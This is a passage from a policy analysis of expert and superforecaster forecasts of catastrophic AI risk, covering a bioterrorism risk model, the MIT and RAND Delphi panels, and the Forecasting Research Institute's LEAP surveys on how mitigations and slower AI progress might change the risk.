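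The order of the measures also affects how much risk each one removes. In the first example, the two measures are equally effective, but the first removes 0.54 percentage points and the second only 0.31, because less risk is left. Supporters of either measure could quote the larger figure by assuming that theirs came first.

The measures may also depend on each other in ways this multiplication ignores. Experts who spoke to Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the study, for his own report often compared the defences against bioterrorism to slices of Swiss cheese. Each defence has gaps, and a gap in one matters more when the others are weak. For example, if AI could teach an attacker how to get around screening, screening would be more effective when the AI also refused to help.

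### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Participants in the 2025 study could arrive at their forecasts in any way they liked. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) instead breaks the risk into steps and multiplies the estimates for each. Its model covers "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without a state or terrorist organisation behind them. It uses six estimates: how many people might have the means, how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities or other obstacles would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and the likely number of deaths.

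Righetti compared the present with a future in which AI can help plan an attack and raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus like influenza. He assumed no new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and then gave their own estimates.

| Estimate | Minimum deaths | Yearly risk now | Yearly risk with more capable AI | Increase |
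|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2025 study (any human cause) | 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| Righetti (lone attackers) | 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.85 points |
| All eleven reviewers (lone attackers) | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| The six expert reviewers (lone attackers) | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4 points |

The figures are similar but describe different events. Righetti's threshold is a tenth as high, which should make his estimates larger, but he also left out states, larger groups and accidents, which should make them smaller. These differences may roughly cancel out, but only by chance. His scenario also differs from the one behind the 1.25% figure, which assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts.

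The estimates aren't independent of the 2025 study or of each other. Righetti used answers from that study to help set several of the numbers in his model, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters because they had given high-quality responses in it. All the reviewers saw his figures before giving their own, which he acknowledges could have anchored them. He accepted that risk to give them more information, and noted that people in the larger study had answered without seeing anyone's estimates. The reviewers' lower forecasts are therefore more informative than their broad agreement, because anchoring would have pulled them towards his.

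Breaking the risk into steps shows where people disagree. The median superforecaster's estimate of how likely science and engineering graduates were to attempt an attack was about three times Righetti's, although superforecasters are usually the less worried group. The reviewers were also more certain about some steps than others. Their 90% ranges spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for the expected deaths.

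Righetti's own range for the yearly risk with more capable AI is 0.15% to 13%. The low end equals his central estimate for today's risk, so he can't rule out that the risk will stay at that level.

In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of people who could make a virus about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people have less training, and he thinks such people are less likely to try. He also assumes that more of them would try if success became easier, and the combined increase in ability and willingness accounts for much of the added risk. A safeguard that discouraged people from trying could therefore be as valuable as one that stopped them from learning how.

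He says that safeguards could lower the risk significantly, but doesn't forecast by how much. Because the model multiplies its steps, though, it can show what the experts in the 2025 study were assuming. To cut the risk by 68%, the two safeguards together would have to prevent about two out of every three epidemics that lone attackers would otherwise start. This sounds possible for amateurs who depend on a chatbot and a mail-order company, but less likely for a trained virologist, who needs the chatbot less.

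Righetti values 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion. At that rate, the safeguards would be worth about $7 billion a year, since they would avoid 850 deaths a year in the model. This is a minimum because it counts only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, and it applies only if AI has enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. Legislators could compare this figure with the cost of checking DNA orders, but the cost of keeping the best AI models closed would be much harder to estimate.

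The probability of an epidemic also does not measure how severe it would be. In Righetti's second scenario, AI or other technology also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000. The 2025 study used a single threshold of 100,000 deaths, so a safeguard that prevented only the worst epidemics would hardly have changed its results.

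### The forecasts after 2025

By the time Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel of 77, an LLM had already met the virology-test condition from the 2025 study. With that condition met, the earlier forecasts implied a baseline of about 1.5%. The panel's median was 0.3%, even though its wider definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

This doesn't prove that the conditional forecast was wrong, since a different panel may have started from different views. There are also other possible reasons for the missing increase. Most of the 2025 participants expected the test result after 2030, so to them a result in early 2026 would have meant that AI was advancing alarmingly fast. Once a model had passed, people could see that the world looked much the same and might have decided that the test was easier than they had thought. Developers had also added biosecurity protections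 to some models by then. If these protections explain the low forecast, that would support the 2025 experts' view that safeguards work, but nobody asked the panel about this.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, after learning that LLMs had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. Twenty-six of them lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of forecasts also narrowed noticeably, perhaps because participants had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results.

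The panel then forecast the risk if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Its median forecast was 0.7% if a quarter of the novices with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of those without. If half succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 experts forecast if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The trial's tasks were only part of that work, so the two forecasts aren't exactly comparable, but their similarity suggests that the earlier figure wasn't peculiar to one group of 46 people.

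Both sets of answers imply that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. When the panel assumed that 50% of novices would succeed instead of 5%, a tenfold increase, its forecast of the risk rose only about fourfold. A safeguard that kept AI from teaching these skills would probably also reduce the risk by a smaller percentage than it reduced the number of people who had them.

Parry and colleagues report no new forecasts of how safeguards would change the risk, so the 0.4% still reflects what people thought before the virology result and the trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which AI models now forecast human-caused epidemics too. Its thresholds can count economic damage as well as deaths (for example, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage), so its forecasts won't be directly comparable with those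 from either survey.

Events in 2028 will do little to show which forecasts were right. If no such epidemic happens that year, a forecaster who said 0.3% will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance, and one who said 1.5% a 98.5% chance. Even 50 years in a row without one would be only about 1.8 times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.3% as with one of 1.5%, and AI and the laws around it would have changed many times by then.

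## Two expert panels without superforecasters: the MIT and RAND studies

The biosecurity study tested two safeguards against one kind of disaster. Two other panels, made up of experts but no superforecasters, considered AI risks more broadly. Both studies used the Delphi method. Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked how likely a catastrophe was with and without mitigations, but didn't specify the mitigations. Romanosky and colleagues specified 11 categories of law and policy, but asked how desirable and feasible they were, not how much each would lower the risk.

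### How a Delphi study works

RAND developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to find out whether experts agreed on a question. A typical study goes like this:

1. Researchers choose a panel and write the questions.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The researchers remove the names and show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons.
4. Each expert answers again and can keep or change the earlier answer.
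5. After one or more further rounds, the researchers report the final answers, including any disagreement that remains.

Suppose four experts put the chance of a catastrophic AI cyberattack between 2% and 10%, and a fifth says 60%. She explains that she added up five years of losses from many attacks, while the others imagined one huge attack. Some of them will probably change their answers in the next round, because they now know they were answering different questions.

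Because the answers are anonymous, nobody knows whether the 60% came from a famous professor or a junior analyst. Saeri and colleagues say that this reduces the influence of status and the pressure to conform. Anonymity can't remove that pressure entirely, because experts who see the spread of answers can still tell when their own are far from the rest. If the answers move closer together, the experts may have learned from each other or just moved towards the middle.

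A Delphi panel is much less demanding than the 2022 tournament. Its members never debate directly, and neither study seems to have paid people for accuracy or for predicting what others would say.

### The MIT panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those who gave an employer, about 45% worked at universities and only nine (4%) at a frontier AI company.

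Participants did not need a forecasting record, because the researchers thought that telling 24 technical risks apart required knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. The researchers acknowledge that their experts' probabilities may be less accurate as a result, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks.

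The experts gave probabilities only for risks they said they knew about. This makes sense, but the people who chose to specialise in a risk may be unusually concerned about it. It also makes some groups small, with only 34 specialists in environmental harm compared with 163 in the transparency of AI systems.

Many panel members are also among the paper's nearly 190 authors. One author, Elie Alhajjar, also co-wrote the RAND study, so the two projects aren't completely separate.

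### Dividing 100 points

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, democratic norms and the environment. The table shows the two easiest to measure.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate or severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
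| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

An expert might put 5 points on negligible harm, 10 on minor, 30 on substantial, 35 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. That expert's probability of catastrophe is 20%, and the published figure is the mean of all the experts' probabilities.

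Experts did this for each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as before and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

### Catastrophe with and without mitigations

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table gives the mean forecasts for five of the main risks. The reductions in the last column are approximate because Saeri and colleagues round some figures.

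| Risk | Specialists on the panel | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 points (45%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points (43%) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points (39%) |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 8 points (47%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 points (58%) |

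"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). False information fell from 12.8% to between 5% and 10%.

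Readers can't add these figures together. If AI helped terrorists make a virus because a company had rushed out an unsafe model, the same disaster could count under three of the risks in the table. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the figures as if the risks were independent, because they are probably linked. Under that assumption, 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would give a 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, chance of at least one. The study did not ask for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe.

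The study offers three possible reasons why the largest risks fell by the most percentage points. Experts may think that these risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way, or the larger risks may have had more room to fall. The study can't separate these explanations, but room to fall doesn't explain everything, because power centralisation started slightly higher than competitive dynamics and fell by less.

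A plausible reason for that difference is that ordinary safety measures do little to stop a few companies from becoming extremely powerful. One expert wrote that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition", and that antitrust cases move slowly. But if companies and governments are making a serious effort on safety, a race may already have eased, so part of the large fall for competitive dynamics may come from assuming that effort. The difference could also be chance, since there were only about 70 or 80 specialists for each risk.

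The estimates for individual risks are fairly imprecise. Under business as usual, the 95% confidence interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. False information could therefore easily have missed the list of 18 risks. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a convenient reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below it.

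All 24 reductions in average severity are statistically significant, which shows that experts consistently expected mitigations to help. This is unsurprising, because the scenario involved cost-effective efforts. A measure has to be effective to be cost-effective, so the scenario almost assumed that the efforts would work.

### How answers moved between rounds

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, experts saw anonymous comments, summaries of those comments and charts of the panel's answers. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries.

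Saeri and colleagues report the final forecasts without comparing them with those from earlier rounds, so the paper doesn't show whether the average probability of catastrophe rose or fell. But the written comments show that some people changed their minds. One expert revised their scores after deciding that competition could cause quite severe harms. Another first rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to the risks of many AI systems interacting, then changed this to "highly vulnerable" after reading other people's arguments.

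Other experts refused to change their ratings. One kept a low rating for governments' responsibility for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for crimes. This is a disagreement about what "responsible" means, and seeing more answers would not settle it.

The survey may also have discouraged experts from changing their answers. In later rounds, it automatically filled in each expert's previous answers. This saved time in a very long survey, but it also let experts keep an answer without reconsidering it, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that an expert weighed the new arguments and rejected them.

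After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed most about subjects with little historical evidence, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. For most of the risks in the table above, the mean is therefore an average of widely differing estimates.

### How ordinary losses can count as a catastrophe

A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year. Several experts used this yearly figure in their comments, which suggests that they were adding up many separate losses instead of imagining one disaster. One wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". If losses are added up this way, a catastrophe by 2030 is close to certain, and it might consist of millions of people each losing a few thousand dollars.

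At their 2025 rate, the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion in five years. Not all of these losses involve AI, but they show how low the $100 billion threshold is if experts count cumulative losses. The researchers had already raised the threshold from $10 billion after testing the survey, because some existing harms exceeded that amount every year. The change left a gap in the scale, and one expert asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

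The same expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, they would lose $100 billion in wages. That would be a catastrophe on this scale even if the engineers found better jobs the next year and everyone else benefited from cheaper software, because the scale doesn't subtract benefits.

A minority with this reading could strongly affect the mean. If a tenth of the specialists gave a 90% chance of catastrophe and the others averaged 13.3%, the overall mean would be:

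0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 13.3% = 21%

This matches the actual figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The example is invented, and the real answers may have been spread quite differently. But it shows that a published figure of 21% doesn't mean a typical specialist believed 21%.

The five levels may also have raised the estimates. People who divide points among several levels tend to put some in each, and an even split would give catastrophe 20%. An expert who thought a catastrophe had a one in 10,000 chance would have had to give that level almost no points. This could help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% with mitigations in place, even for toxic content and unequal performance across groups.

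One of the 24 risks, "AI welfare", hardly fits the scale. It concerns harm to AI systems that might be able to suffer, but none of the ten areas of harm covers AI systems. Saeri and colleagues leave it out of their main charts because experts found it hard to rate, but the statement that all 24 risks stayed above 5% includes it.

For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, which used thresholds such as 800 million deaths. Their highest figure is more than 60 times the top of that range. The difference in thresholds probably explains much of the gap, but the MIT study also used different people, a different survey and means instead of medians, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

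### Mitigations that nobody specified

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short. They worried that a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. The six participants in a trial understood the phrase to mean realistic measures for the near future, but the researchers acknowledge that the experts may still have imagined different policies.

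The experts' comments show that they had different policies in mind. For dangerous capabilities, one expert imagined controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release and incident reporting. For misalignment, another expected much of the reduction in risk to come from slower AI progress and from governments forcing labs to adopt basic security. For the loss of human control over decisions, a third thought of labels showing where content came from and screens offering users a choice.

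The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore an average over many different policies. If half of the experts imagined strict laws that cut the risk by 16 points, and half imagined company guidelines that cut it by four, the average reduction would be ten points, although no expert had imagined a policy with that effect. The experts seem to expect reasonable efforts to remove somewhat less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities, but legislators can't use this result to choose which law to pass.

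One expert objected to the phrase "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on nuclear safety and that AI needs the same approach. Someone who shares this view might expect stricter measures to reduce the risk much further. The 12% is the risk that remains after cost-effective efforts, and more expensive ones might remove some of it.

Another expert noticed that their forecasts differed by about five points between the scenarios, and wondered how much bias was behind "a shift of a round number like 5-10%". People in the biosecurity study may similarly have adjusted their first answer by habit. Here, too, every expert gave both forecasts, so the researchers can't compare separate groups that each saw only one scenario.

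Business as usual also no longer accurately describes the world. The panel finished in November 2025, before the White House secured its accord with six AI companies and told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Some of what the panel called mitigation has therefore begun, though it is unclear whether this amounts to the effort the experts had in mind.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, says the experts' answers point to the need for enforceable rules because voluntary action is insufficient. This may be right, since the experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing the risks, and some mentioned competitive pressure. But the researchers list as a limitation that they did not ask which mitigations would work. The case for enforceable rules is their interpretation, and the experts' probabilities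 don't test it.

### The RAND panel

Romanosky and colleagues asked about more specific policies. Over three online rounds in January and February 2025, their 24 US-based experts rated 11 categories of measures that might encourage AI developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. RAND published the results in March 2026.

The ratings covered desirability and feasibility. In a policy study, desirability usually means whether a measure's benefits would outweigh its costs and side effects. Feasibility usually means whether someone could get the measure adopted and make it work.

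| Most promising categories | Least promising categories |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Mandatory safety standards |
| | Government-imposed restrictions on actors |

The panel found the desirability and feasibility of most categories uncertain, and even the most promising ones had limitations. RAND's summary ranks the categories in words, without scores, so it doesn't show how far mandatory audits came behind voluntary standards.

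By the final round, participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have persuaded each other by pointing out practical obstacles, or they may have been reacting to the news. In the weeks when the panel was answering, President Trump took office (on 20 January 2025) and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That would have given American experts good reason to become more pessimistic about federal rules. The study can't separate the two explanations because it had no comparison group that answered again without seeing other participants' comments.

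Participants also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on the promising measures that don't need federal action. They expect progress to depend on state governments, industry and other private organisations. Well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours could help. Safe harbours would protect researchers from legal action when they look for flaws in AI models.

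### A feasible policy may not be an effective one

An expert might give mandatory audits a low rating because he or she thinks that audits would not reduce the risk, that they would reduce it but cost too much, or that Congress would never require them. Only the first reason is about whether audits reduce risk.

With invented numbers, suppose an audit law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points but has a 5% chance of passing. Voluntary standards would lower it by only half a point but have an 80% chance of adoption. The expected reductions are:

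- Audit law: 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points
- Voluntary standards: 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.4 points

An expert could reasonably call voluntary standards more promising while believing that the audit law would reduce the risk six times as much. The expected reduction may be the right guide for a charity with little influence over Congress, but a legislator with a deciding vote should care much more about the 3 points.

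Grant and Smart (2024), in *ROMPER*, describe a three-round expert panel that separately rates how effective a policy is and how easily governments could implement it. A panel on AI policy could do the same and also estimate the probability of catastrophe with and without each law. Its members could then disagree about politics without affecting the estimates of risk.

### What the panels imply about audits and licences

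Another group of experts thought much better of audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports their survey responses on 27 measures. The top three were independent audits before a model's release, risk assessments before release, and the sharing of safety incidents and security information. More than 60% of the experts agreed with each of these in all four risk areas covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

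This doesn't necessarily contradict the RAND panel. Experts in the 2024 survey judged whether measures would be effective and technically feasible, while RAND's participants judged whether compulsory audits were desirable and realistic in the United States. An expert could support audits and still doubt that the government should require them now, for example because there are too few qualified auditors or no agreed standards to audit against. The two studies also had different participants, so some of the difference in results may be real disagreement about whether audits work.

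Events since early 2025 have made mandatory audits look more feasible than the RAND panel expected. The White House's demand for outside auditors is close to a compulsory audit, and it did not require a new law. But Congress still has not passed comprehensive legislation, and the five to ten years the panel considered have barely begun.

There is less evidence on licensing. The closest RAND category is "government-imposed restrictions on actors", because a licence would restrict who may train or release a powerful model. But that category could also include very different measures, such as banning particular companies or countries from buying advanced chips. The panel gave the category a low rating, which suggests that it would have been sceptical of licensing but does not show what it thought of any particular scheme.

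If the experts in the MIT study counted audits and licences among the pragmatic mitigations, and no other part of the package increased the risk from dangerous capabilities, then audits and licences together could lower that risk by at most about ten percentage points. But if the experts shared the RAND panel's doubts, many of them would have left such rules out as unrealistic. Audits and licences could then reduce the remaining 12%, but neither panel was asked by how much.

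## The 2026 expert panel on AI catastrophe and the automated forecasts that followed

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes both experts and superforecasters, and the institute has surveyed them regularly since June 2025. The MIT and RAND panels had no superforecasters, and each finished within three months. In LEAP's ninth survey, or "wave", which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked participants how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity if it improved slowly, and how likely if it improved rapidly. Readers can use the two answers to estimate roughly what a law that slowed AI down might achieve, although the institute did not ask about such a law.

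### Who is on the panel

The panel had 339 experts at the time of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on its design. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and the rest earned it on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website.

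This group is much broader than the thirty or so AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Its members' views also seem to differ little by profession. In the first three waves, the institute compared the four kinds of expert on questions about AI progress, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

With such a large panel, each person does less work. Participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and they wrote down their reasons but did not debate them. By comparison, the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on a single subject.

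### Slow and rapid progress

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The first wave, in 2025, used similar scenarios, with a moderate one in between. Its examples of rapid progress included AI that writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives catastrophe forecasts only for the slow and rapid scenarios.

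The table shows the experts' median forecasts of a global catastrophe caused by AI. The forecast in the middle row comes from the same survey but is not conditional on any particular pace of progress.

| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid minus slow | 0.92 points | 4 points | 8 points |

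The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The larger increase for 2030 makes sense, because an AI that is still only an office assistant in 2030 is very unlikely to have killed 800 million people by then, but a dangerous one could still appear in the 70 years before 2100.

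Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster AI progress raises the risk, because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

Participants also forecast the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. The median expert said 15% by 2100 with rapid progress. The institute calculated what share of their total each expert attributed to AI, and the median was 67% in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. If AI's 2% in the slow world is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which leaves about five percentage points for other causes, as in the rapid world (15 − 10).

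These sums are rough because they combine different medians, but they suggest that the typical expert did not expect advanced AI to prevent many pandemics or nuclear wars. If AI did prevent them, slowing it down would save fewer lives than the forecasts of AI catastrophe imply.

### Has the gap of 2022 narrowed?

In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives the experts' median for a global AI catastrophe but not the superforecasters', so it can't be used to compare the two groups again. It does give superforecasters' medians for a smaller disaster and for government restrictions.

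The experts' median is now 5%, less than half the 2022 figure. The institute recruited a different group of experts, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has become less worried. The definition of a catastrophe is nearly the same, but AI must now cause it "directly", which might exclude a few scenarios that participants counted in 2022. Even if the superforecasters' median were still about 2%, the ratio between the two groups' medians would have fallen from nearly six to two and a half just because the panel had changed.

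The two groups' medians were close on most questions where both are available, including several from the eighth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes that wave.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| US, UK or EU restricts the release of an AI system by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
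| Most panellists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. They now expect it three years earlier than experts do, though the definitions differ. Superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a slightly higher probability than experts did, while the public gave it only 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such a disaster happened by 2050, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. This implies a probability of about 31% by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Participants most often expected the disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

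In 2022, however, the groups disagreed much more about what advanced AI would do to the world than about when it would arrive. Someone can expect a $100 billion cyberattack and still think it nearly impossible that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. So although the table is good evidence that the groups now agree about the pace of AI, it is weak evidence that they agree about catastrophe.

In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, participants forecast AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

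That is the reverse of the 2022 tournament, where the experts accounted for most of the change. LEAP's participants don't argue with each other, so nine months of news about AI may have persuaded the superforecasters of something that months of debate had not. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress even more than the experts had. They therefore also had more to correct. But most individuals changed little. About 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than that. The scale covers good effects as well as bad ones, so a higher score does not imply more fear of disaster.

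### What slowing AI might do to the risk

Suppose a law cut the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 10%, and progress was slow in all other cases. Using the experts' medians for 2100, the risk of an AI catastrophe would be:

- Without the law: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%
- With the law: 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%

The law would lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points, or 30%, and avoid at least 9.6 million deaths in expectation. The same calculation for the other dates gives smaller reductions.

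| Date | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Reduction | Experts' median with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.31% | 0.17% | 0.14 points (45%) | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.6 points (30%) | 2% |
| 2100 | 4% | 2.8% | 1.2 points (30%) | 5% |

Assuming a 25% chance of rapid progress reproduces the experts' unconditional forecasts for 2030 and 2050 almost exactly. For 2100 it gives 4% instead of 5%, and matching the 5% would require a 37.5% chance. The mismatch could arise because the moderate scenario is missing, or because medians from different questions don't have to be consistent with each other.

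In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The experts never gave a 25% chance of rapid progress themselves. The institute first reported the 23% figure as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers noticed the difference. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid.

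The illustration also assumes that slow AI progress is equally safe whether it results from a law or from technical difficulty. A legal slowdown could be more dangerous, because developers might be able to catch up quickly once the law expired. It could also be safer, because a government able to enforce such a law could probably enforce other safety rules too.

The calculation includes only the law's effect on the pace of progress. Compulsory safety tests might also reduce the risk without slowing AI, but the panel's forecasts can't be used to estimate that reduction. The calculation also leaves out the moderate scenario. If the law turned rapid progress into moderate progress, with a risk of, say, 5% by 2100, it would lower the risk by 0.15 × (10 − 5) = 0.75 percentage points instead of 1.2.

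Finally, the 15-point cut in the chance of rapid progress is made up, and the estimated reduction in risk is proportional to it. A law that cut the chance by three points would lower the risk by only 0.24 points. Participants did not forecast how much any law would slow AI, which may be the hardest part of the estimate.

Slowing AI would also have downsides. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth survey wave, on AI's benefits, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. On these forecasts, making rapid progress 15 percentage points less likely would mean about 170,000 more expected deaths from these diseases in 2050. If that gap grew steadily from zero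 in 2026, the additional deaths would total about 2 million by 2050, compared with at least 4.8 million expected deaths avoided by then through the lower risk of catastrophe.

The two totals are close enough that the case for the law could depend on effects they leave out. The median expert also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, so these three diseases account for only part of the harm from slow progress. But a catastrophe could kill far more people than the minimum of 800 million.

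### An even chance of restricting a release

The panel also forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave this a 50% chance by 2030. The median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Participants who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. They also pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date thought voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary, and added that governments usually regulate how people use a product and rarely whether a company may release it.

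Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count. The timing fits the second group's argument. But the order was still a serious intervention, and readers who know only that the question is unresolved would miss that.

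This forecast gives the chance that a government will act, but not the effect of that action. A follow-up question about the risk of catastrophe with and without a restriction would have been especially useful, because both groups thought a restriction was as likely as not. The institute's summary of the ninth wave includes no such question, and the scenarios in the tenth wave are again about the pace of AI, not policy.

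When the panel launched, a reader asked for conditional forecasts about specific measures to reduce risk. Someone replied on the institute's behalf that it mostly studies risk in separate projects, such as the biosecurity study, for which it can recruit people who know the particular danger well. This is reasonable, but the institute's largest panel has not yet forecast the effects of the options open to legislators.

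### Four AI models answer the same question

In September 2026 the institute began asking AI models about catastrophe too. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a public dashboard with forecasts from four of the most capable language models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute takes only one model from each family. It picks them by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one number.

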